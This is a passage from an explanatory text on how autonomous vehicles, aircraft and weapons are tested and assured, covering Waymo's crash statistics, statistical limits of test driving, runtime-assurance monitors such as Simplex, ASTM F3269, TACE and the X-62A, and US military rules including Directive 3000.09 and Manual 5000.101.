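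Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) qualified another engineer's reading of their results by adding that the test cars would have to drive in the same range of conditions as human drivers, and meet each condition as often.

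### Waymo's record and the objections to it

A commercial fleet has since driven almost that far. In September 2026, Waymo published a comparison based on over 270 million miles driven without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of June. The company's total had been 220.6 million at the end of March, so the fleet was driving roughly 50 million miles a quarter. Most of this evidence comes from a public service already in operation, which is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's point about testing before release.

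| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| With any injury | 82% |
| With a serious injury or death | 95% |
| With an injury and involving a pedestrian | 93% |
| With an injury and involving a cyclist | 86% |
| With an injury and involving a motorcyclist | 82% |

According to Waymo, the 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes. This implies that its cars were in about 185 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's method, the margin of error for 185 crashes is about 14%, so the reduction is between roughly 79% and 85% after allowing for chance. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the reduction, and the important objections are about whether the comparison is fair.

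The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo's announcement also combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the zero-failure formula applies.

The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports objections from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group. It noted that Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023 and put Waymo's total at about 0.004% of that. At 270 million miles, the share is about 0.008%. But a crash rate's precision depends on the number of crashes, not on the share of the country's driving, just as an opinion poll can be accurate when it samples a tiny share of voters. The small share matters more if Waymo's miles differ from other people's.

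The group also objected that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo replied that this probably could not explain such a large reduction, since an empty car can still injure people outside it. The 93% reduction for pedestrians supports Waymo's reply, because empty seats don't make pedestrians any safer. Empty cars could still account for part of the overall 82% reduction.

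Another dispute was about crashes in which airbags inflate, which researchers use as a sign of severity. Waymo said that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty, and that it also counts airbags that inflate in the other vehicles involved.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so the results are not evidence about freeways. The five areas also have mild winters or little snow, but in July 2026 Waymo was preparing to operate without human drivers in Denver, where snow is common. Waymo chose the methods and benchmarks itself, although it publishes the data and invites others to check them.

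Crash rates also leave out bad decisions that hurt nobody. The car that passed the school bus in Austin did not crash, and the recall over closed construction zones came in June 2026, the last month of the comparison. Having fewer crashes than human drivers is important, but the cars can still have a specific fault in how they respond to a closed road.

### What a software update does to the count

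The zero-failure formula requires p to stay the same throughout the trials. An engineer who updates the planner after 250 trials without a failure cannot add 49 more and claim 299, because the new version may have a different failure rate. Strictly, the count restarts at zero, even if the update was meant to make the van safer.

Waymo's 270 million miles include more than one version of its software, since the company updated its cars after the school bus incidents in 2025. The average over all those miles therefore describes the fleet's past better than it describes the version now on the road. Waymo is also moving its newest driving system to a different car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, which still had a human specialist on board in July 2026.

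If a fleet of this size received an update every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate was below about 16 times the human rate of 2013. One month could be informative about injuries, however. At the rates implied by Waymo's figures, the cars would be in about 12 crashes with injuries, compared with 65 for human drivers over the same distance.

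An update can also change which situations the vehicle encounters. If a new version of the van's planner avoids left turns across traffic, the van will drive through more side streets. Old records of how often each situation occurs are then out of date, even if the streets haven't changed.

A vehicle that learns in the field changes even without an update. The Department of Defense warns that such a vehicle may "forget" its original training for rare but important situations, because it learns mostly from common ones. A van that spends a year in light traffic might become worse at handling an ambulance, and a test from the start of the year would not reveal this.

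Discarding all the old evidence would also be wasteful if an update changed only the wording of a message to the dispatcher. The Department recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier evidence with new results. In a simple version, engineers might judge 500 clean trials of the old software to be worth 200 of the new, so 99 clean trials of the new software would bring the total to 299. The result depends heavily on the figure of 200, which engineers choose by judging how similar the two versions are. Rerunning the old tests on the new software can support that judgement.

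### Growth curves

Testers can measure whether the vehicle improves over successive updates instead of restarting the count after each one. They plot failures against miles or hours and fit a growth curve, as engineers already do to measure the reliability of machines. The Department of Defense suggests counting major and minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions.

A common model for the total number of failures after t miles is N(t) = atᵇ, where a and b are numbers fitted to the data. If b is less than 1, failures are becoming rarer. Suppose the van has made 40 wrong turns after 1,000 miles and 80 after 4,000. The failures doubled while the distance quadrupled, so b is 0.5.

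The average so far is two wrong turns per 100 miles, but the model estimates the current rate as b × N(t) / t, or one per 100 miles. The rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the total distance driven, so reaching one wrong turn per 1,000 miles would take 400,000 miles in total. A company with ten vans might decide to improve the planner instead of relying on more practice.

The forecast depends on engineers continuing to find and correct faults at the same pace. The Department warns that most of these models do not account for changes in the environment. Even if the planner stays the same, the curve will flatten if the vans move to quieter streets, and it may rise if they start working in a new city.

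Growth curves also depend on having enough failures to count, so they work much better for wrong turns and requests for help than for deaths, which are rare. Because the curves are fitted to past versions, they cannot rule out a serious new fault in the next update.

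## Monitors that limit what a new plan can do

Tests can't rule out a serious fault in the next version of a planner, so engineers also limit the harm that such a fault can do. In runtime assurance, a simpler, trusted program watches the vehicle in operation and overrides the planner before the vehicle leaves a safe region. On the delivery van, this takes four parts:

- The planner chooses the route and speed. It may contain a trained network, and the design assumes that it will sometimes be wrong.
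- The backup controller does one simple thing, such as braking in a straight line until the van reaches a minimal risk condition.
- The monitor measures the van's speed and its distance from whatever is ahead.
- The switch connects the brakes and steering to either the planner or the backup controller.

Many times a second, the monitor calculates whether the backup controller could still stop the van in time. As long as it could, the planner's commands go through. When the margin runs out, the switch gives control to the backup. The monitor needs a rule for what is dangerous, but not a way to evaluate the detour.

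### When the monitor has to act

Suppose the van is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) towards a barrier. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and 0.2 seconds pass before the brakes act. With speed v, delay τ and deceleration a, it needs

d = vτ + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 3 + 22.5 = 25.5 metres

to stop. The monitor must act before the barrier is that close. If it waits until the barrier is 25 metres away, the van will hit it even if the backup controller works perfectly.

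The distance depends strongly on the conditions. In this table, a wet road reduces braking deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, and a late detection adds half a second to the delay.

| Conditions | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 3 m | 22.5 m | 25.5 m |
| Dry road, late detection | 10.5 m | 22.5 m | 33 m |
| Wet road | 3 m | 37.5 m | 40.5 m |
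| Wet road, late detection | 10.5 m | 37.5 m | 48 m |

If the monitor used the dry-road value of a on a wet road, the van would hit the barrier at about 9.5 metres per second (34 kilometres per hour), even though the monitor had followed its rule exactly.

If the monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second, the van can travel another 1.5 metres between checks, so the threshold has to be at least 27 metres. The formula also assumes a constant speed during the delay, but a faulty planner might be accelerating the van at 2 metres per second squared, which would add about 1.3 metres.

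A monitor that always assumed a wet road would avoid the collision, but it would also intervene when nothing was wrong. For example, on a dry road, if the planner began an ordinary stop 33 metres from the barrier, braking at 4 metres per second squared, the van would stop about five metres short. A monitor set for a wet road would already have braked hard at 40.5 metres, perhaps surprising the driver behind.

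Engineers may also weaken the protection to avoid false alarms, as Uber did when it suppressed hard braking for one second in the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Sorting a list is a simple example of runtime assurance. A new sorting program may be fast but contain mistakes. A short checking program can confirm that the result is in order and that no items are missing. If the check fails, an older, slower program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again, so the final list is correct even when the new program makes a mistake.

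A vehicle can't repeat a bad second of driving in this way. The monitor has to act while the backup can still recover, which is why the stopping distance matters.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the design to a 1998 paper on safely upgrading control software while it is in use. That paper called the design Simplex. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis from Sha's university, describes Simplex as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so that the system keeps the safety of the second while gaining the features of the first.

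Aviation needed this kind of monitor because regulators normally ask for evidence of how engineers developed each piece of flight software, and a trained network or a bought-in component may lack that evidence. ASTM, a standards organisation, published its first guidance on the subject as F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The second edition of F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has a wider scope and presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring the complex function during design.

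The standard uses its own names for the parts. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the second edition, describe them roughly as follows:

| Name in the standard | On the van | Must engineers assure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The planner | No |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the other trusted parts use it | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Compares the distance ahead with the stopping distance | Yes |
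| Switch | Chooses whose commands reach the brakes | Yes |
| Recovery function | Brakes to a stop | Yes |

The trusted parts have to meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a planner's failure could be catastrophic, its monitor needs the most demanding level. Runtime assurance therefore lets developers verify a smaller program, but to the same standard.

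The most useful rule in the standard requires that every operating point where the complex function may work has a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the vehicle safe. Where either is missing, engineers have to add it or forbid operation there. The van's backup controller fails this rule on a railway crossing, because the tracks are a bad place to stop. The company could add a second recovery function that drives clear of the tracks, or keep the van away from railway crossings.

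A second recovery function can conflict with the first. If there is a barrier just beyond the tracks, one monitor might signal the vehicle to brake while another signals it to keep driving. The standard requires a clear priority between monitors but lets the designer choose it.

Designers also need a rule for returning control to the planner. If the planner regained control as soon as the van had slowed enough to pass the monitor's check, the van might speed up, trigger the monitor again and continue in jerks. The planner could instead regain control only after the van had stopped and the planner had produced a new plan that avoided the barrier.

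A person can be the recovery function. In one of the standard's examples, an autopilot that learns in flight has an automatic backup, and the pilot is a second backup. The coverage rule still applies, so the person has to be able to take over in the time available. The van's 25.5 metres allow 0.2 seconds, far less than drivers needed in the take-over experiments.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues that appeared in a journal in 2023, classifies later designs by two choices. The first is how the monitor determines what is safe. Explicit monitoring uses a region that engineers define in advance, such as all combinations of speed and distance that satisfy the stopping formula. Implicit monitoring predicts what the backup controller would do from the vehicle's current state. The second choice is whether the system switches to the backup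 completely or only corrects the planner's command.

### Limits on place, command and plan

A geofence is a boundary on the map that a vehicle must not cross. In a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones, described by Nagarajan and colleagues, a monitor ends the flight if the aircraft violates its geofence, so that it can't fly on over a populated area, even if this means losing the aircraft. Similarly, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to stop or ask an operator if it can't complete an attack within its set time and area.

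A filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle safe. If u is the command sent to the vehicle and uₚ is the planner's command, the filter chooses the u that minimises ‖u − uₚ‖² among commands that keep the vehicle in the safe region. On a dry road, the stopping formula limits the van to 13.2 metres per second when the barrier is 20 metres away and 9 metres per second when it is 10 metres away. A filter would enforce those limits and otherwise leave the planner's commands unchanged. The van could still turn into a side street, whereas a full switch to the backup would stop it before it got there.

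*Guardrails*, a filter for aircraft that Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe, blends two commands instead of solving a minimisation problem:

u = (1 − λ)uₚ + λu_b

Here u_b is the command for a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot or planner has full control. As it approaches a limit, λ rises towards 1. The method takes less computation than many other filters, which matters because a realistic model of an aircraft has many variables.

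To set λ, the program uses implicit monitoring. It predicts the backup manoeuvre over the next T seconds and finds the smallest safety margin:

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), min h(φ(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T }

In this formula, x is the aircraft's current state and φ(θ, x) is its predicted state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The function h measures the margin to the limit, and h_b measures whether the manoeuvre ends in a condition that the backup can maintain. If h_I is negative, starting the backup now would no longer guarantee safety.

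Suppose a diving aircraft is 400 metres above its minimum altitude and would lose another 250 metres while pulling out of the dive. Its real margin is 150 metres, as long as the manoeuvre ends in steady flight. A monitor that checked only the current altitude would act too late.

A monitor can also check a whole plan before the vehicle adopts it, where a designer might otherwise require human consent. If the van has enough charge for 12 kilometres and the planner proposes a 14-kilometre detour, the monitor rejects the plan. The van then keeps its old plan or, if the street is closed, waits at the kerb. This check can catch a mistake several kilometres before a distance monitor would detect any danger. It can't account for a cyclist who appears after the van has accepted the plan, so the van also needs the distance monitor.

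### Safe tests of unsafe software

Monitors are useful on test ranges because a tester wants to find out what an unproven planner does in difficult situations, while the range's safety officer wants to keep the aircraft from leaving the range or hitting anyone. The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test, and expects it to let testers explore unusual cases more aggressively.

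*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes such a wrapper, called TACE, built by researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Its main safety component, the Watchdog, runs on board the aircraft. It compares the aircraft's behaviour with limits the test staff have set and sends corrective commands to the autopilot, for instance to circle in a safe place. Staff can add or change no-go areas during the flight. Another component feeds simulated aircraft and vehicles into the software's sensor data.

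The Watchdog has to work when the radio link fails, because a drone out of contact is one of the dangers it is meant to control. While the link works, safety messages go ahead of other data, and an emergency stop waits for at most one other message to finish. The patent *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments* (Scheidt, 2016) also gives the monitoring equipment its own navigation and radio, so a fault in the drone's navigation would be less likely to mislead the Watchdog.

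In flights at the Army's Aberdeen test range, the researchers used scenarios designed to make a small drone's software break rules on permitted areas, minimum distance from other vehicles and maximum bank angle. They reported that the Watchdog could prevent unsafe actions. The flights also tested whether ground staff could take control at any time. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works on a small aircraft with fairly simple limits, but weaker evidence that it would work on a fast aircraft or one whose safe region changes from moment to moment.

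The limits can also affect each other. Suppose a drone flies straight at a boundary at 20 metres per second and the Watchdog takes one second to start turning it. At a bank angle of 45 degrees, the turn has a radius of about 41 metres, so the Watchdog must act at least 61 metres before the boundary. If another limit restricts the bank angle to 30 degrees, the radius grows to about 71 metres and the Watchdog must act at least 91 metres before the boundary. A range officer who reduced the permitted bank angle as a precaution would therefore make the geofence unsafe unless they also increased its margin.

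The Air Force first flew TACE in tests on a hand-launched drone, according to SAE International's *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system* (2018). Johns Hopkins APL describes TACE as the safety watchdog for the Air Force's Autonomy Prime programme, which evaluates new autonomy software.

### The X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight software, now including AI. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that a protection system proven in the late 1990s monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Calspan, which supplies the aircraft's simulation system, says the safety pilot can also disconnect the controller at any time.

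The school left the safety trips unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. AI software then flew the aircraft, including in a mock dogfight against a human pilot in September 2023. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said all of these tests counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. He also called the trips disconcerting, because for a moment after one occurs, "things still look like they're going bad".

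Singletary and colleagues tested *Guardrails* on the same aircraft in September 2024. A human pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on acceleration, altitude and area in 14 tests over five flights, and the filter kept the aircraft within them every time. Having a pilot try to break the limits is a good test of a monitor because it doesn't depend on the planner making a mistake. But by the zero-failure formula, 14 independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%.

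Simulation provides separate evidence that the filter can restrain AI software. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a related filter kept a neural network within its limits on a detailed model of the X-62A, after the researchers tuned the filter's parameters. Such a filter may need retuning for a different aircraft.

The AI had more to do in the latest flights. In April 2026 it used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft 27 times over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A parallel series tested an outside developer's autonomous agent and stronger rules to keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). To judge how well the AI flew the intercepts, a tester would also want to know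 how often a safety trip or a pilot had to interrupt it.

An earlier project on the aircraft, in which AI software practised evading missiles, used another type of monitor. The Aviationist (2026) reports that algorithms measured how closely the AI's behaviour in flight matched its behaviour in simulation. A difference means that the simulated results may not apply in flight, though it isn't necessarily dangerous.

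The Air Force is now moving the work to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July that AI software was flying a converted F-16 in Florida, with a pilot on board who can switch between human and AI control. The school expected to choose three research projects for the X-62A for 2027 and 2028 but received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026, in Ukrainian).

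All these aircraft carry a pilot as the last means of recovery. An aircraft with nobody on board would need another one, which the crewed flights don't test. If its safety trip only stabilised the aircraft and then waited for a pilot, the recovery would be incomplete.

### Whether the planner still needs testing

In principle, a monitor could remove the need to test the planner's safety. According to ASTM, one benefit of its standard is that engineers can upgrade the complex function after certification with little change to the certification. If the van's monitor prevents every collision, a new planner can't cause one, so the company doesn't have to repeat 299 clean trials after each update.

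The monitor and backup keep the van safe regardless of what the planner does only if they never fail. Let q be the probability that the planner creates a dangerous situation on a trip, and m the probability that the monitor or backup then fails to deal with it. The probability of an accident is q × m. If q is 1 in 100 and m is 1 in 1,000, the van has an accident on 1 trip in 100,000. If an update makes the planner ten times as likely to cause danger, accidents also become ten times as likely, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

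A monitor fails more often if the same fault can affect both it and the planner. Suppose that 1% of dangerous situations come from a sensor fault that also keeps the monitor from detecting the danger. The monitor then fails in about 1.1% of dangerous situations instead of 0.1%, and the accident rate rises to about 1 in 9,100 trips. For example, a monitor that relied on the Cruise taxi's own description of the scene would have missed the woman under the car, just as the planner did.

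The Department of Defense also considers it a significant challenge to define the safety boundary and check it in real time. The van's boundary depends on speed, distance, grip, slope, load and the movements of other people. A table with ten values for each of these six factors would have a million entries. A simpler boundary is easier to check, but it has to be more cautious, so the van would make more unnecessary stops.

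The monitor also uses computing time. If it delays the brakes by another 0.05 seconds, the van needs 0.75 metres more to stop, so the monitor has to account for its own delay. The monitor also makes the vehicle more complex and needs its own verification and validation. Testers can replace the planner with a program that deliberately drives towards barriers at many speeds, on wet and dry roads. They also need long ordinary drives to count the false alarms.

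Careless testers can miss a planner's faults when a monitor intervenes. Suppose the van completed 299 trials without a collision, and the monitor intervened in 12 of them. The van passed with its monitor, but the planner failed in about 4% of the trials. If the monitor was used only for testing, or was a safety driver who won't be there in service, the company has to count the 12 interventions as failures.

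Even a perfect monitor wouldn't show that the planner does its job. Scheidt and colleagues argue that testers should judge autonomous systems by how their actions affect the operator's objectives, and Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that cautious interventions often prevent a system from completing its task. Stopping can also cause trouble, as when dozens of Waymo taxis waited in San Francisco's streets during the power cut.

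The van could take a legal, collision-free detour and still reach a pharmacy ten minutes after it closes. No limit on speed, distance or area would prevent this. Engineers could add a rule about closing times to the monitor, and then rules about urgent medicines, refrigerated parcels and customers who are out until six. Each rule would catch some bad plans but make the monitor harder to verify, and runtime assurance depends on the monitor being much simpler than the planner.

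## How the US military tests and approves systems that act without an operator

Whether a vehicle is armed mainly determines who in the US military decides if its tests and monitors are good enough for it to enter service. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for weapons and replaced a 2012 version. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered another rewrite on 5 June 2026, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. Anyone preparing a weapon for review now needs to check which version is in force.

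### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the 2023 directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Suppose the Army wants a drone that patrols a coast and attacks missile launchers. Small changes in the design move it from one class to another:

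| What the drone does | Class | Senior reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs launchers, unarmed, and plans its own route | Outside the directive | No |
| Finds a launcher and attacks it if the operator approves | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Finds a launcher and attacks it unless the operator vetoes | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| Finds and attacks launchers with nobody watching | Autonomous | Yes |
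| Shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship, under supervision | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, exempt |

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is whether an operator must approve a target or can only veto it, which is the difference between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This applies only to targets, so a semi-autonomous drone may change its route, its height and when it fires without approval, as long as an operator chose what it attacks.

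An operator can also choose a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of target doesn't count as a group. A drone ordered to destroy every launcher of a certain model would therefore be selecting its own targets, even though a person had specified the model.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles. If the Army bought the delivery van to carry spare parts, the directive wouldn't require any review before the van could re-route itself, even though a heavy van on a bad detour can kill people. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing recommends the directive's testing principles as good practice for every autonomous system, armed or not.

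### When the drone runs out of time or space

A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive doesn't set specific limits on the time or area.

Suppose a commander lets the drone search a square of 10 by 10 kilometres for 40 minutes. It finds a launcher 200 metres inside the boundary, driving outwards at 15 metres per second. A diving attack takes 20 seconds, during which the launcher travels 300 metres, so the drone would hit it 100 metres outside the square. The drone has to predict this before it dives, or be able to break off during the dive. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the drone can't contact the operator, so it must give up the attack.

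The drone can re-plan its search any number of times within the square, so the rule depends on the drone having the correct time and position. An enemy who sends it false satellite signals could cause it to attack outside the square while its log records a position inside. The directive requires realistic tests against opponents who take countermeasures, and false satellite signals are an obvious countermeasure to include.

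### The two senior reviews

A panel of three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a second panel of three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, sit on both panels. The third member is the under secretary for research and engineering on the first panel and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment on the second.

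| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows people to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
| Testing | The programme has plans for realistic tests | Tests have assessed reliability and effectiveness |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards and a monitoring regime are in place |
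| Correcting bad behaviour | No separate check | Engineers have shown they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The first review can stop a bad idea early, when stopping it costs little, but it mostly examines designs and promises. The second review, before fielding, examines the evidence. "Fielding" means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so the Army could fly the drone in a live exercise before the second panel had reviewed it.

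The directive sets no pass mark and leaves research officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It requires "sufficient confidence", to a standard that fits the harm an unintended attack could do. Showing with 95% confidence that the drone attacks the wrong thing less than once in 1,000 attempts would take 2,995 trials without a failure, according to the zero-failure formula. Few programmes could afford that many live attacks, so the panel has to judge how far to trust simulations.

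Some autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews. The main exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or other drones against objects such as incoming missiles. For bases and crewed vehicles, it covers only attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers, which also leave a supervisor the least time to intervene. The Patriot crews of 2003 had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, and a battery doing that job today would probably qualify for the exemption. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon for a non-exempt purpose, such as hunting boats with a ship's missile defence. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

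Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the reviews restrain anything. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. It cited a 2019 report by Congress's research service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through the original senior review. It also cited an official who declined to discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) later found the Pentagon still quiet about which weapons it had reviewed. This silence could equally mean that the process is strict enough to discourage weak proposals or that hardly anybody uses it.

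### Certifying one task at a time

Engineers do most of the developmental testing between the two reviews. The Department of Defense's guidebook of September 2025 advises them on methods such as coverage measures, growth curves and runtime assurance. The guidebook states that it "is not a directive", so programme managers do not have to use these methods.

One of those methods, task-based certification, changes what a test decides. Testers traditionally check a system against each written requirement and pass or fail it. Here they check whether it can do a particular job in realistic conditions, and certify it for that job alone. The guidebook compares this with the way people earn qualifications step by step in training. For an Army version of the delivery van, the record might look like this after a year:

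| Task | Result | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver parts on base roads by day | Reliable in all trials | Yes |
| Take a detour around a closed base road | Reliable where the map is current | Yes, on mapped roads |
| Deliver parts on base roads at night | Two late stops for pedestrians | Not yet |
| Drive in a convoy on public roads | No trials | No |

The Army could use the van for the first two tasks while engineers worked on the third. Troops get something useful sooner, and testers can withhold a certificate without ending the whole programme.

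Splitting a job into tasks can also hide problems. If the van completes each of a mission's five steps 98% of the time, it completes all five only about 90% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. Separate certificates for night driving and for detours also wouldn't show that the van can manage a detour at night, and ten tasks make 45 such pairs.

A vehicle that plans its own route can also choose one that its certificates don't cover. If a tree blocks the base road, the shortest detour may use a public road, where this van is not approved to drive. Either the planner has to stay within the certificates, or a monitor has to reject any plan that goes beyond them. According to the guidebook, other drawbacks are that realistic scenarios take time to build and that judging a complex task can be subjective.

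### Test data the developers never see

Operational testing comes next, with real users. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also known as Manual 5000.101, is an order and took effect in December 2024. Each programme also needs a "trusted agent" who helps look after the test data. The manual distinguishes four collections:

| Data | Purpose | Do developers have it? |
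|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the software | Yes |
| Validation | Checking its progress and adjusting the learning process | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model, with the same data for developers and testers | Yes |
| Independent test | Measuring how it performs in operation | No |

Developers who have the test pictures can tune the software to them, even unintentionally. Suppose the coastal drone recognises 98% of launchers in the shared pictures but only 81% in the secret ones, which include launchers under snow and camouflage nets. The second figure is the better guide to how the drone will perform on the coast. The manual requires the independent collection to include situations unlike the training data and allows for misleading inputs.

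The hidden pictures become less secret each time testers describe a failure in detail, because developers learn something about them and can fix that case alone. Adding new material over time, which the manual lists as an option, should help with this as well as with coverage. To test a planner, testers also need secret scenarios that react to its choices, because a fixed set of pictures can't show what lies down a road the drone wasn't expected to take.

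The operational testers also look for emergent behaviour, which the manual defines as unexpected behaviour that arises when simple parts interact. For example, if ten of the drones are each programmed to keep 200 metres from their neighbours, one that moves aside to avoid a hill could force the next to move, and so on down the line until the last drone leaves the permitted area. Every drone would have followed its rules, so testing a single drone would not reveal the problem. Testers must record such behaviour and use it to plan later tests.

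People are part of the system under test. The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. A drone that scores well on image recognition could still do badly in this evaluation if its operators approve whatever it proposes.

### Software the manual leaves out

The December 2024 version of the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples with known answers, because test procedures for it are the most mature. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which produces new material such as text. The manual says it will be updated when test procedures for these other kinds are ready.

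The gap affects vehicles that re-plan. If the coastal drone recognised launchers with supervised learning but chose its routes with a planner that learned by trial and error, the manual's procedures would cover only the launcher recognition. A driving model like Alpamayo-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it produces a trajectory, would probably fall outside the procedures too.

Directive 3000.09 requires thorough developmental and operational testing of any autonomous weapon, whatever software it contains. But testers have to devise part of the method themselves, so two teams may test in different ways. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Congress used the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year to require a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses.

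### When the tests have to be repeated

An approved weapon will still receive updates. The directive's rules for updates use the idea of an operating state, meaning the system's current status. The coastal drone might have five: travelling, searching, tracking, attacking and returning. A state transition matrix is a table showing which states can follow each state. With five states, there are 20 possible changes from one to another, though the designers would forbid many of them.

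After a software change, testers have to check that critical safety features still work and identify any new operating states. The Pentagon's operational test office then directs separate tests of each new or revised state. A change in the state transition matrix, which shows how the system can move between states, may mean repeating the operational test of the whole system.

Two invented updates show the difference. The first makes the drone wait for a second drone before it attacks. Waiting is a new state, which raises the number of possible changes to 30. Testers would want to know what happens if the second drone never arrives. The second update adds no state but lets a returning drone start searching again if it has fuel left. Testers would still have to check the time limit again, because a drone that gave up an attack when its time ran out could now turn round and find another target.

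Changes in a retrained planner are harder to detect this way, because the planner can keep the same five states and the same matrix and still choose very different routes and moments to attack. The directive relies on broader wording for such cases, which requires testers to identify "other relevant changes" and programmes to monitor for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more tests. If the software, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the senior officials approved, the weapon must go through both reviews again. Somebody has to judge what counts as a substantial difference, and a long series of small updates may never reach that threshold.

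Test results can also become outdated when the software hasn't changed. Engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The Department of Defense's guidebook uses this example to warn that troops will want to use autonomous systems in new ways too. Aircrews could adapt how they used the bomb, but an autonomous system has no continuous operator, so testers have to show that a new use works. The enemy can also change the conditions, for instance by painting launchers to look like fuel trucks. Manual 5000.101 therefore tells programme managers to set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs more testing.

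### Systems that learn in service

A system that keeps learning after delivery can change without anyone announcing a new version. The guidebook describes test results for such a system as only a snapshot. The system's performance may drift, or gradually move away from what the mission needs. In the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, what the system learns in service replaces nearly all of its original training.

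Regular retests can detect this. Suppose the coastal drone handles 95% of rare situations correctly when it enters service, and each week testers run it through 100 simulated ones, drawn at random from a large collection. If the drone has not changed, it has about a 0.4% chance of failing 12 or more, so 12 failures in one week would be a good reason to investigate. But over a year of weekly tests, an unchanged drone has about a 20% chance of setting off at least one false alarm, so the testers should repeat the test before grounding the drone.

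If 50 drones each learn separately, after a few months the Army has 50 slightly different systems, and testers can't tell much about the others by testing one. The Army could instead let one drone learn, test the result, and copy it to the rest, but it would lose some of the speed that makes learning in service attractive.

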